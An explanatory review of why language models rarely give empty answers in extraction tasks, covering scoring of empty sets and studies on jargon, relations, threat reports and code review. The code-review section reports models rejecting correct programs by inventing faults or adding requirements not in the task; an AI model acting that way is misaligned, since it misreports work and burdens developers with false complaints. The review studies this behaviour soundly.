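# Why language models rarely return an empty answer, and how prompts and user information change that

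## What an empty answer is and when it is the right one

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text in reply to a written request, or prompt. People often use them to pick things out of a document, such as the technical terms in an abstract, the companies in a news story, or the faults in a contract. When nothing in the document qualifies, the correct output is an empty answer, a valid output indicating that no item qualifies, such as an empty list or a null field. Models often list something anyway. Marking more items than qualify is called over-identification, and it is clearest when there is nothing to find, because every item listed is then wrong.

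### Four outputs that look alike

When someone asks for a list and receives no items, the result may be an empty answer, an abstention, a refusal or a technical failure.

An abstention is an output stating that the model cannot or should not answer, for example because evidence is missing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a test that draws on 20 datasets, gives the example of a dog owner who has a prescription of 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, without stating the dog's weight. The dose depends on the weight, so a good reply asks for it or points out that it is missing. A refusal declines a request as harmful or not permitted, and Kirichenko and colleagues treat it separately from abstention. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention more broadly as any refusal to answer a query, whether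 because of the question, the model's knowledge or a conflict with human values. That breadth makes sense for a survey of chatbots, but the narrower sense is more useful for selection tasks because the broad one groups together outputs that need quite different fixes.

An empty answer is most easily confused with an abstention. "No jargon here" means that the text has no terms this reader would find unfamiliar. That can be false, and one can check it by going through the terms with the reader. "I don't know" means that the model lacks the evidence to decide, which can be true even when the abstract is full of jargon. A model with no information about the reader has grounds to say "I don't know" but not "No jargon here".

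Some tests combine "I don't know" and "none of the above" into one answer. In *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024) wrote 2,900 multiple-choice questions, each with a single option reading "I Don't Know/None of the above". In half of the questions, they replaced the correct choice with a plausible wrong one, so "none of the above" is true, but a model needs knowledge of the subject to establish that. However, 900 of the questions are about Carnatic music, the classical music of southern India, and a model that knows nothing about it can pick the same option out of ignorance and earn the same mark.

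An empty answer, such as an empty list, is still text, even if it is only a pair of brackets, and a program can check for it. A technical failure returns no text and makes no claim. OpenAI warns developers that a model can use its whole output allowance on hidden reasoning, so the customer pays and sees nothing. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* describes another such failure, in which a response ends normally but has no content, typically after the model has received the result of a software tool. Refusals can also be distinguished from empty answers. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* describes a separate refusal value that appears in place of output in the requested format.

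Researchers can lose these distinctions again when they clean the data. *Evaluating Structured Information Extraction with Open Models* (2026) substituted an empty table whenever a model returned the wrong columns or surrounded the table with extra text. If every document contains rows to extract, the empty table is still scored as a failure. But if some documents contain none, a formatting error on one of them would count as a correct empty answer.

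### Choosing for one reader

Jargon identification is a useful case for studying empty answers because the right list of terms depends on the reader. It is a personalised selection task, which means choosing items from a text for a particular user, so the right set differs between users and may be empty. Guo, Chang and colleagues (2023) define the task formally in *Personalized Jargon Identification for Enhanced Interdisciplinary Communication*. Given a researcher, represented by a set of publications R, and an abstract containing a set of terms T, the task is to predict the subset of T that is unfamiliar to that researcher. The definition sets no minimum size for this subset. *Explain Less, Understand More* (2025) likewise focuses on terms that may be unfamiliar to an individual researcher given their background.

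Even readers who share a discipline can differ too much for a single list of unfamiliar terms to suit them all. Guo and colleagues asked 11 computer scientists to rate 956 terms from 100 abstracts outside their field, on a scale from 1 (never heard of it) to 5 (deep understanding), and counted ratings of 1 and 2 as unfamiliar. All 11 agreed on only 19% of the terms, and they split about evenly on another 15%.

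Only readers can report what they know, and their reports are sometimes wrong. When Guo and colleagues asked each participant to define ten of the terms without looking anything up, the results matched the earlier ratings 81% of the time. Some sets are therefore wrongly recorded as empty, and others wrongly recorded as non-empty. Medical imaging has a similar problem. *USE-Evaluator* (Ostmeier, Axrelod and colleagues, 2022) had three neuroradiologists outline stroke damage on the same 200 scans. One left 21 scans blank, another left 38 blank, and the third left none. When several people judge the same question, they can vote. *TyDi QA-WANA* (2025), a question-answering test with three annotators per question, counts null as the right answer only if at least two of them found no answer in the article, so a model gets no credit for matching a single annotator's null. Personalised tasks can't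 use a vote, because another reader may know different things.

Ordinary errors can also make a model miss many empty answers, even if it has no particular bias against returning them. Suppose a reader knows all ten terms in an abstract, and a model judges each term separately and wrongly flags a familiar term one time in ten. If the errors are independent, the chance of a correct empty list is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. Halving the error rate raises it only to about 60%. These figures are rough, because real errors probably cluster by reader and by topic.

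### Precision, recall and the F-score

Researchers usually score a selection task with precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of the marked items that really qualify. Recall (R) is the share of the qualifying items that the model marked. The F-score combines them:

F_b = (1 + b²)PR / (b²P + R)

With b = 1 the two count equally, which gives F1. With b = 2 recall weighs more, which gives F2. The tilt is easier to see in raw counts. If TP is the number of correct marks, FP the number of wrong marks and FN the number of missed items, the same formula reads

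F_b = (1 + b²)TP / ((1 + b²)TP + b²FN + FP)

so under F2 a missed item weighs four times as much in the denominator as a wrong one. Nishal, Lee and Diakopoulos (2024), in *De-jargonizing Science for Journalists with GPT-4*, chose F2 for exactly this tilt, since they judged that catching as much jargon as possible made for better reading.

An abstract might have ten candidate terms, of which a student finds three unfamiliar and a specialist finds none. Suppose a model returns the same six terms to both readers, including the student's three. The student's list then has precision 3/6 = 0.5 and recall 3/3 = 1, which gives a respectable F1 of 0.67 and a rather good F2 of 0.83.

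For the specialist, precision is 0/6, or zero, and recall is 0/0, which is undefined because there was nothing to recall. The F-score can still be calculated from raw counts, and it is zero. If the model had correctly returned nothing to the specialist, precision, recall and F-score would all be 0/0. In such cases, according to the documentation of scikit-learn, a popular Python library, the function *precision_recall_fscore_support* issues a warning and returns 0 by default. A perfect empty answer then gets the same F-score as six wrong terms. The user can change the setting so that the function returns 1 or drops the case from the average.

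### Scoring an empty set

The table works out the average F1 over the two readers for three possible systems. Each row is a different rule for empty sets.

| Rule | Six terms to both readers | Six to the student, none to the specialist | None to either reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out readers with no unfamiliar term | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| A correct empty answer scores 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Ignore a correct empty answer | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
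| A correct empty answer scores 1 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Pool all marks, then compute one F1 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0 |

If an evaluation leaves out specialists who marked no terms, a system that always lists six terms looks the same as one that returns an empty list when it should. Evaluators can easily exclude these readers without noticing, because recall is undefined when a reader has marked nothing. Nishal and colleagues, for instance, report recall for the abstracts in which their human readers had marked something.

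Reading-comprehension tests once made the same omission on a much larger scale. SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, originally paired each question with a paragraph guaranteed to contain the answer. As Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) pointed out in *Know What You Don't Know*, a system could do well by selecting whatever phrase seemed most related to the question, without checking that the paragraph supported it. Other test makers found questions with no answer in the text and excluded them from the final versions of TriviaQA and NewsQA.

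For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write 53,775 questions that seemed answerable from a given paragraph but were not. One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling, without naming it, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question asks for the name of the 1937 treaty, and the Act is the plausible wrong answer. About half of all wrong answers to the unanswerable questions, from both people and systems, exactly matched the plausible wrong answer that the crowdworkers had chosen.

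On these questions, a response scored 1 if it said there was no answer and 0 otherwise. The best of the study's three models reached an F1 of 85.8 on the old test. The same design, retrained on the new data, scored 66.3, compared with 89.5 for humans. Rajpurkar and colleagues call the correct response abstaining, and Kirichenko and colleagues include SQuAD 2.0 among their abstention datasets. But strictly, "this paragraph does not contain the answer" is a claim about the text, so it is closer to an empty answer than to abstaining.

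The 1-or-0 rule also has a drawback, because it can reward a system for never answering. A program that never answered would have scored 48.9 on SQuAD 2.0, because 4,332 of the 8,862 test questions had no answer. In the table, the system that always returns nothing scores 0.50 and beats the one that lists six terms for everyone, although an empty answer is useless to the student.

The organisers of a track at TREC, a long-running series of information-retrieval contests, worked through this trade-off in public. In 2016 and 2017 their contestants' systems watched Twitter and pushed up to ten tweets a day to match a user's interest profile. On some days, which they called silent days, nothing relevant appeared. Hubert, Moreno and colleagues (2017), in *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About TREC RTS*, describe three ways of scoring such a day:

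- EG-0 gave every system zero, whatever it did. Under this rule, as they put it, "it never hurts to push tweets", and the organisers abandoned it in 2017.
- EG-1, the main measure in 2016, gave 1 for silence and 0 for anything else.
- EG-p, the main measure in 2017, took off a tenth for each irrelevant tweet, so that one slip still earned 0.9.

The EG-p rule would give the specialist's six unwanted terms a score of 0.4, so it at least distinguishes a model that makes one mistake from one that marks everything. But a system that never returns anything still gets full credit on silent days under both EG-1 and EG-p. *EveTAR* (2017), a collection of Arabic tweets, includes a baseline called Silent that never pushes anything, and this baseline did better on the subset of the data with more silent days.

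The remaining rules in the table are also in use. *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise* (2026), which scores how well software outlines structures in scans, ignores a structure that is absent from both the reference and the prediction, and gives 0 if only one of them contains it. This penalizes marking a structure that isn't there but gives no credit for correctly leaving it blank. *ElectroChemLLM* (2026), a system that extracts data from chemistry papers, pools its counts, so entries predicted for a paper with no matching correct entries count as false positives. Pooling counts the six wrong terms but doesn't show that one reader received them all.

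Scoring empty and non-empty cases separately avoids most of this. *An LLM-enabled semantic-centric framework to consume privacy policies* (2025) reports one F1 for passages that should yield something and another for passages that should yield nothing. *MeshMetrics* (2025), a software package for scoring medical images, gives full marks when reference and prediction are both empty, but warns that many such cases can inflate the average and suggests reporting them separately. Ostmeier and colleagues add a present-or-absent test for scans whose lesion is tiny or missing, because the absence of a lesion can determine how doctors treat a stroke. With separate scores, the model that sends six terms to everyone gets 0.67 for the student and 0 for the specialist, a failure that an average would hide.

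## How over-identification shows in jargon and other extraction tasks

While building a tool for science journalists, Nishal and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, to mark the jargon in scientific abstracts for two particular readers. It behaved much like the model in the worked example, listing terms for every reader and every abstract. GPT-4 Turbo is old now, but the same pattern appears in other extraction tasks, including some tests of models from 2026.

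### Jargon lists for two readers

The 64 abstracts came from March 2024 computer science preprints on artificial intelligence, human-computer interaction, and computers and society. The readers were two of the study's authors. One was a PhD student in human-computer interaction and AI with a few published papers. The other was a second-year computer science undergraduate who had taken some courses in machine learning and software engineering. Each reader marked terms that were hard to understand or infer from context and that made the abstract harder to follow. A term could be a whole phrase, such as "Lagrangian-guided Monte Carlo tree search". After the first five abstracts, the two compared notes on what each counted as jargon.

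GPT-4 Turbo received each abstract with a short description of the reader. Guo and colleagues had already found that facts about a researcher could help a model predict which terms were unfamiliar to them. Nishal and colleagues adapted the idea for people who aren't scientists. In informal trials, they got more consistent results by describing what a reader had done than by giving the reader's self-rating, such as 3 out of 5.

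The model marked a median of 4 more terms per abstract than the PhD student, who marked about 2, and 5 more than the undergraduate, who marked fewer than 4. Median recall was 0.68 and median precision was 0.33.

Precision that low follows almost directly from the length of the lists. If a reader marks two terms and the model returns six, precision can't be higher than 2/6, or 0.33, even if both terms are among the six. The model was fairly good at finding the terms readers marked, but it also returned many that they hadn't.

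Splitting long phrases into pieces doesn't explain why the model marked more terms than the readers did. Splitting would raise the model's count without flagging any extra text, but it would also make the model's terms shorter. Nishal and colleagues compared the lengths and found that the model's terms were longer than the readers', by 0.3 words on average.

GPT-4 Turbo also never returned an empty list, while the readers occasionally did. Its excess terms alone could explain this. If the model added wrong terms at random, averaging four per abstract, it would add none to only about 2% (e⁻⁴) of the abstracts.

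The reader descriptions did affect how many terms the model marked. It marked more for the undergraduate than for the PhD student, which matches the difference between the two readers' own lists. Nishal and colleagues take this as a sign that personalisation is feasible, and it probably is, but the longer lists were less precise. Median precision was 0.27 for the undergraduate and 0.33 for the PhD student, even though the undergraduate found more terms unfamiliar, which should have made it easier to mark correct ones. In the 20 cases where precision was 0.15 or lower, the model had marked more terms than usual and the reader fewer. Nishal and colleagues found nothing in the abstracts to explain why.

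This was a pilot study with serious limits. The two readers were authors who knew the study's purpose, both worked or studied in the field that the abstracts came from, and the study used only one model and one family of prompts. Whether the prompt allowed an empty list also matters a great deal. The paper prints the reader descriptions but leaves the prompts to a code repository, and it mentions no instruction about empty lists. Nishal and colleagues suggest prompts that "encourage empty responses" as a future improvement, which implies that theirs did not. The study therefore can't show whether the model tends to over-identify jargon or was responding to a prompt that called for at least one term.

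### Unrelated pairs and passages with nothing in them

Relation extraction gives a cleaner test, because the prompt can offer the empty answer as one of the labels. The prompt gives the model a sentence and two things mentioned in it, and the model chooses the relation between them, such as USED-FOR or PART-OF, or NO-RELATION. In *Hallucination-Resistant Relation Extraction via Dependency-Aware Sentence Simplification and Two-tiered Hierarchical Refinement*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model from Alibaba, on SciERC, a collection of scientific text. The model assigned a relation to 1,430 of the 1,475 pairs that had none, or 96.9%.

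Another 980 pairs did have a relation. When Yang and colleagues tested the model on only these pairs, without NO-RELATION as a choice, its precision was 38.5%. When they added the unrelated pairs and the NO-RELATION label, precision fell to 16.2%, while recall hardly changed. Testing only on related pairs would therefore have overstated the model's precision by more than a factor of two.

The published counts imply that the model marked 95% of all candidates as related (the flagged share), while only 40% really were (the base rate). The model rarely answered NO-RELATION, and it doesn't seem to have reserved that answer for unrelated pairs. It rejected 3% of the unrelated pairs. By subtraction, up to 8% of the related pairs also ended up without a relation, though some of those were probably unusable outputs rather than deliberate rejections.

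The wrong labels were concentrated in a few relation types. The model wrongly applied EVALUATE-FOR 851 times, though that label was correct for 92 pairs, and wrongly applied FEATURE-OF 427 times. Both labels are loose enough that they could be stretched to fit many pairs of technical terms in the same sentence. A model that starts by looking for the best-fitting relation will usually find one that fits slightly.

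This result comes from a 14-billion-parameter model working without examples, so it may not generalise. Yang and colleagues ran the test to motivate their own method, which simplifies the sentence, trains the model further and then has it review its answers. They report that the method reduced the rate of false relations to an average of 7.9% across eight datasets, so a model of this size can learn to answer "no relation" most of the time.

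In legal extraction, the problem arose when document search failed. *The impact of LLaMA fine tuning on hallucinations for name entity extraction* (Vargas, González Coene and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that collects disability percentages and compensation amounts from Argentine court rulings on traffic accidents. The system searches a ruling for the relevant passages, then has a model extract the values. The search found the right passage a little over 80% of the time. When it failed, the model received a passage without the value and should have returned nothing.

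The accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-2 7B dropped by 19.4 points when the passages came from the real search instead of a perfect one, because the model tended to supply a value even when the passages lacked one. Vargas and colleagues then built a test set containing only passages that lacked the value. The 7B model did very poorly on it, and further training on the extraction task improved its score by about 48 points. The much larger LLaMA-2 70B rarely made up values even before that training, which improved its score by only about 8 points.

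It isn't obvious why the training helped. Vargas and colleagues trained on two versions of their data. In one, some passages were paired with values that weren't in them, which should teach a model to invent values. In the other, they removed those passages instead of labelling them as empty. So if the 7B model learned to leave fields blank, it probably didn't learn this from passages labelled as empty. The test is also dated, since both LLaMA-2 models come from 2023. But the gap between them suggests that small models fail partly because they are worse than larger ones at reading and following instructions.

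### Current models and long reports

Newer and stronger models still over-identify when documents are longer. Qian (2026), in *From Unreliable to Usable*, had models read cyber threat reports, which are long accounts of hacking campaigns, and extract the groups behind an attack, the software vulnerabilities involved and the techniques used. Qian tested two cheap models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, and added OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol to see whether a flagship model would do better.

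On the 93 test reports, the two cheap models had recall between 0.81 and 0.98 and precision between 0.06 and 0.34. They did worst on vulnerabilities, where GLM-5.3-Flash returned an average of 15 identifiers per report, while the answer key never had more than two. GPT-6.1-Sol did no better on vulnerabilities, with recall of 0.90 and precision of 0.057. The cheap models' average stated confidence was above 80%, although at most about a third of their answers were correct.

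Part of this result comes from the scoring. The key lists only the main vulnerabilities of each campaign, but every vulnerability a model extracts counts as a prediction. If a prompt asks for the vulnerabilities in a report and the key contains only those the attackers used, a model that lists them all will score very poorly. An earlier audit of other models on the same reports matched only the main items and found precision of 0.67 to 0.72. So I wouldn't read 0.057 as the chance that GPT-6.1-Sol is right about a vulnerability in ordinary use.

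### Three causes of a false positive

To find out what the wrong answers were, Qian sampled 360 items that the two cheap models had extracted. Two other language models judged whether each item appeared in the report and whether it belonged to the incident, and a third settled their disagreements. When Qian excluded borderline cases, the first two judges agreed well (a kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). After weighting the sample to match the full output, Qian found that 1.2% of the items had no support in the report. 65.6% appeared in the report as background, such as a vulnerability from another attack, and 19.9% were relevant to the incident but missing from the answer key.

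Qian presents these as shares of the false positives, but they add up to 100% only if you include another 12.7% of items that matched the key. Without those items, the shares are roughly 1%, 75% and 23%, and the ranking stays the same. No human checked the labels. The sample also doesn't include GPT-6.1-Sol, although almost all of that model's wrong vulnerabilities appeared somewhere in the reports.

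Invented items are the easiest of these errors to catch, because a program can often look them up. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on attaching codes from SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary, to the clinical terms in hospital discharge summaries. When the models worked from memory, between 11% and 19% of their codes did not exist in the US edition. Many of these codes would be invalid in any edition, because the last digit of a SNOMED code is a checksum and the models got it wrong.

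The models also invented codes for phrases that should not have been left blank. Born and colleagues took the 100 phrases that most often received a fake code from each model, and in every setup at least half of them had a valid code. Offering the models five real codes to choose from got rid of almost all the fakes, but precision was only 16% to 20%, so most of the codes they chose were real but wrong.

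Items that a report mentions but that aren't relevant are harder to deal with. In another experiment, Qian inserted a sentence about a fake vulnerability into 45 reports and stated that it was unrelated to the case. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still linked it to the incident 26.7% of the time, and GLM-5.3-Flash did so 4.5% of the time. Asking a model to check its own work doesn't necessarily help. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged 93.3% of the correct items to be related to the incident, but also 92.5% of the wrong ones that the report mentioned, so a second pass of that kind would remove few of the wrong items. GLM-5.3-Flash did better, accepting 87.1% of the correct items and 50.1% of the wrong ones.

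When the answer key is too narrow, an answer counted as wrong may be correct. Hacking groups go by several names, and strict matching marks "Winnti Group" as wrong when the key has "APT41". In one comparison, accepting such aliases raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's precision on groups from 0.39 to 0.57 with the same output. In the medical data that Born and colleagues started from, annotators had labelled phrases such as "BLOOD Glucose" in some places but not in others, so a model that marks every occurrence gets a false positive wherever the label is missing.

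The extra terms GPT-4 Turbo listed as jargon seem most like Qian's background mentions. This is an inference, because Nishal and colleagues didn't sort the extra terms by cause. The task was to pick phrases out of a short abstract, so the model probably invented few of them, and a term can be real, technical and correctly copied but still familiar to the reader. For example, one abstract about security flaws in hardware designs contained "SystemVerilog", a programming language, and "Common Weakness Enumerations". Both are technical terms, but whether either belongs on the list depends on what the reader already knows.

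The jargon task is arguably the harder of the two. A threat report often contains evidence that a vulnerability belongs to an older attack, so a careful model could work that out from the text. An abstract contains no evidence about whether a particular undergraduate has seen a term before, so GPT-4 Turbo had to judge that from two sentences about the reader.

Some of the surplus probably also comes from the answer key. The two readers marked terms that got in the way of understanding, which is a stricter standard than unfamiliarity, because a reader can follow an abstract without knowing a programming language it names. If the model listed every unfamiliar term, it would return more terms than the readers marked, even if it judged their knowledge correctly. People also misjudge their own knowledge, as Guo and colleagues found when they asked researchers for definitions, so a few of the "wrong"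 terms may have been ones the reader couldn't have explained.

### Finding faults in work that has none

Invention seems to play a much bigger part when models are looking for faults. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with one correct program and one buggy one, and asked whether the code met the written requirement. The models could not run the code. Answering "yes" for a correct program is equivalent to an empty answer, because it means there is no fault to report.

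Even when the prompt asked only for a yes or no, the models often rejected correct code. On HumanEval, a widely used set of short Python problems, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each rejected 26.2% of the correct programs, and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B rejected 57.3%. On a second set, MBPP, GPT-4o rejected 35.9%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 58.5%, and Llama 3.1 8B rejected 74.7%.

Most of the models did worse when they also had to explain any fault and fix it. GPT-4o's false rejection rate rose from 26.2% to 73.2% on HumanEval and from 35.9% to 87.9% on MBPP. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose less, from 26.2% to 36.0% on HumanEval. Mistral Small 3.1 rejected correct code slightly less often on HumanEval when asked only for an explanation, but its rate rose to 48.8% when it was also asked for a fix.

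The extra strictness did catch some bugs. On MBPP, GPT-4o accepted 19 buggy programs when it gave only a verdict and none when it had to explain itself. But requiring an explanation also raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 184 to 451. Whether that's a good trade depends on how much harm a missed bug would do, but a developer would have to look through a lot of false complaints.

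Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 false rejections by the reason the model gave. Almost half (48.2%) made a broad claim that the logic was wrong or that steps were missing, often without an input on which the code would fail. Another 14.1% added a requirement that wasn't in the task, and 13.2% cited boundary cases that the code handled correctly. Few cited style or speed. Most of these rejections therefore cite a fault that doesn't exist, whereas Qian's models hardly ever named a vulnerability that the report didn't mention. I think this is because an extraction model can fill a list by copying strings from the page, but correct code contains no fault to copy, so a model that reports one has to make it up or misread something.

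A few rejections may also be fair if the requirement is ambiguous and the reference program follows only one interpretation.

Newer models can do far better, at least when there is a definite answer to check against. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested 12 models on medical physics calculations, such as how long a radiotherapy machine should run to deliver a given dose. Each model acted as a second checker of a colleague's work and saw either the full worksheet or only the final result. Half of the calculations were correct, and the other half contained one planted error each. Five models caught at least 96.7% of the errors and raised false alarms on at most 4% of the correct calculations.

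The other seven were less reliable. Four of them raised significantly more false alarms when they were shown only the result, without the worksheet, perhaps because they made their own mistakes and then attributed the mismatch to the colleague. Some models also missed real errors. In a follow-up test, three of the weaker models accepted 16 to 18 of 20 worksheets that were missing a correction for distance.

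The contrast with Jin and Chen's results has at least two possible explanations. Nusrat's models are newer, and a model can check a calculation by redoing it, while judging code against a written requirement without running it leaves more room for argument. The two studies can't separate these explanations. Catching more faults also doesn't guarantee better judgement. In *MMPCBench* (2026), which tests whether models that handle both images and text point out flawed inputs, the models that detected more errors could also raise more false alarms on valid inputs.

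Even a 4% false-alarm rate can be too high when errors are rare. Suppose a clinic has 10,000 calculations and 1% of them are wrong. A checker that catches 96.7% of errors and raises false alarms on 4% of correct calculations would flag about 97 of the 100 wrong calculations and 396 of the 9,900 correct ones. Only about one alarm in five would be real. Nusrat estimates that when the seven weaker models are given only the result, at most 9% of their alarms would be real. The test makes checkers look better than this because half of its calculations are wrong.

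### Documents where models mark too little

Models don't over-identify in every extraction task. When Born and colleagues had models find and name clinical terms on their own, GPT-5.2 had 72% precision but only 45% recall. Claude Opus 4.6, which found the most terms, still missed nearly half.

Dividing recall by precision gives the number of items that a model marked for every item that qualified, since the correct marks cancel out:

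R / P = (TP + FP) / (TP + FN)

A value above 1 means the model marked too many items overall, and a value below 1 means it marked too few. The jargon figures here are approximate because they come from medians.

| Task | Model | Marked items per qualifying item |
|---|---|---|
| Jargon for the PhD student (Nishal and colleagues) | GPT-4 Turbo | 2.5 |
| Jargon for the undergraduate (Nishal and colleagues) | GPT-4 Turbo | 2.4 |
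| Relations in scientific text (Yang and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-14B | 2.4 |
| Hacking groups in threat reports (Qian) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.8 |
| Vulnerabilities in threat reports (Qian) | GPT-6.1-Sol | 15.8 |
| Terms in discharge summaries (Born and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8 |
| Terms in discharge summaries (Born and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 | 0.6 |
| Terms in discharge summaries (Born and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.4 |

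The discharge summaries contain many more terms to find than the other documents. The answer key has 24,087 terms for 68 test summaries, about 354 each, while the PhD student marked about two per abstract. The models may also have missed fewer terms than the key suggests, because Born and colleagues work for a company that sells a competing system and used its software to add terms to the key. They acknowledge that this favours their own product.

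Models may tend towards lists of moderate length, which would explain the whole pattern, since such lists are too long when two terms qualify and too short when 350 do. None of these studies tested that directly. The long lists of vulnerabilities could equally come from models copying whatever a threat report mentions, in which case their length would depend on the report rather than on any tendency in the model.

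## How training makes producing an output the default

Developers build a chat model in stages, and each stage could affect how readily it returns an empty answer. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text but doesn't reliably follow requests. Developers then fine-tune it on example requests and replies, adjust it towards the replies people prefer, and often reward it for answers that pass a program's check. Most research on these stages uses questions rather than requests for lists, so it bears more directly on abstention than on empty answers.

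### The most probable output is often nothing

A model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including an end token that stops the output. If the end token comes first, the output is an empty string. The probability of a longer output is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, while the probability of an empty string is just that of the end token at the first step.

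This gives the empty string a big advantage over any particular longer text. Suppose a model writes a 20-token translation and each token has a probability of 0.7. The whole translation then has a probability of 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. If the end token has a probability of 0.001 at the first step, the empty string is more probable than the translation, although random sampling would produce it only about once in a thousand tries.

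In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) searched for a translation model's single most probable German output for each of 2,169 English sentences. The search is feasible because every added token lowers the probability, so the program can drop any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one. The most probable output was the empty string for 51.8% of the sentences and for nearly all of those longer than 40 tokens. With a larger and better model, it was still the empty string for 25.8% of the sentences.

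Ordinary decoding methods never returned an empty translation in the same test. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, so it stops immediately only if the end token is more probable than every possible first word. Beam search keeps only a handful of the best partial translations at each step, so it can easily discard an unlikely end token at the first step. Both methods missed the most probable output for more than half of the sentences, and their translations were far better as a result.

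Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, ran the same kind of search on LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, with 1,000 instructions as prompts. The empty string was the most probable output for 70.7% of them. The rate was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Yoshida and colleagues find the drop unsurprising because the fine-tuning data for both versions always contained full responses. For another 46 prompts, Alpaca's most probable output was a written placeholder meaning "no output", presumably because its training data included a few such entries.

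They also explain why the empty string can be the most probable output. A request can have a huge number of good replies, which split the probability among them, but there is only one empty string. They imagine a scientific paper with 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts. If even one training example in a trillion came from a small set of bad outputs, a perfectly trained model would rank a bad output first, though sampling would produce one only once in a trillion times. LLaMA-7B's results fit this account, since most of the prompts for which its most probable output was not empty were factual requests with a single answer.

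The comparison shows that fine-tuning on full responses can make an empty output much less probable relative to other outputs. The search results don't show that chat models have a hidden tendency to return nothing, because the most probable single output can still have a very low probability, and an empty string is a technical failure rather than an empty answer. The models are also small and old.

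Whether a model returns an empty list depends on what it writes right after the opening bracket, where it either closes the bracket or starts an item. Many different items can start with the same quotation mark, so their probabilities add up at that step. Greedy decoding would start an item if that was more probable than closing the bracket, even if the empty list was more probable than any particular list of terms.

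### Few examples with an empty reply

Instruction tuning trains a model on example requests and replies, which raises the probability of those replies. If nearly every request for a list is answered with a non-empty list, a model can't learn from the examples to distinguish "list whatever qualifies" from "list something". The companies behind the leading chat models don't publish their training data, so the share of empty replies in it is unknown.

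The best public hint comes from Kirichenko and colleagues, who tested Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Instruction tuning raised abstention recall (how often the model abstained when it should have) in most categories, but recall fell sharply on questions whose context lacked a necessary detail. The researchers suspect that the open training sets contain too few such prompts. These questions resemble the court passages that gave no compensation amount, for which LLaMA-2 7B tended to supply one anyway.

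Specialised extraction data can contain many examples whose correct output is empty. In TACRED, a standard collection for relation extraction, 78.6% of the test examples have an empty label, compared with 23.9% in GIDS, another collection, according to *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026). Researchers can also add empty examples on purpose. *Instruction-Tuning LLMs for Event Extraction with Annotation Guidelines* (2025) added 15 examples for each original training example, each asking for a type of event the text didn't contain, so at least 15 of every 16 correct outputs were empty.

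Training examples with empty answers probably work best alongside examples with full ones. *FINER* (2026) trained models to answer questions about images, some of which included a false detail. Models trained only on the questions with false details beat the original model, but training on questions both with and without them worked better. The models also improved on kinds of questions that weren't in their training data, so they seem to have learned something more general than the examples.

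A base model can return empty lists without instruction tuning if its prompt contains some. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, describe their entry in a contest where a model has to list, for example, every stock exchange on which a company trades. The correct list is empty for nearly 20% of the test items. They gave the base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B a few completed examples and let it continue the pattern. Where an empty list was possible, about a third of the examples ended in "none". They sampled up to 256 outputs per item and kept only the answers that recurred often enough.

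Khalil and Mourad's system returned an empty list for 89.2% of the items that called for one, and 72.2% of its empty lists were correct. The voting contributed to this, as did a separate check on whether a person was still alive before the system named a city of death. The system scored 0.684 overall, compared with 0.568 for the instruction-tuned version of the same model in its chat format. The gap was widest for areas and seating capacities, which always have an answer, so a reluctance to return empty lists is unlikely to be the main cause. Khalil and Mourad attribute the gap to the instruction-tuned version's worse recall of facts.

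### Raters and longer replies

In preference training, people compare pairs of replies to the same request and choose the one they prefer. Developers often use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a reply, and then train the chat model to write replies that score higher. If people tend to choose fuller replies, the chat model will learn to write them.

A good deal of evidence points to a preference for longer replies. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which collects the published findings, reports that longer replies are over-represented among those raters choose, and that training can greatly amplify a slight skew in the data. But the skew itself may be small. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen replies were only slightly longer than rejected ones, and that whether a reply was a refusal had little effect on which one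 people chose.

Newer reward models may have the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) took school maths problems and varied the length of the answers without changing whether they were correct. An older reward model gave higher scores to wordy answers, while some of the best current ones penalised them. Removing the bias towards length can also cause errors, because people sometimes have good reason to want a longer reply. Two of the methods in *Reward Bias Substitution* weakened the link between length and reward, but more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favoured the longer reply.

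None of these studies compared an empty list with a full one, and a long reply doesn't necessarily list many items. It might only explain why nothing in an abstract counts as jargon. Raters might also favour full lists more directly. A rater who sees six plausible terms next to "none" has to go through the abstract to find out that "none" is right, and a rater in a hurry might just pick the six terms.

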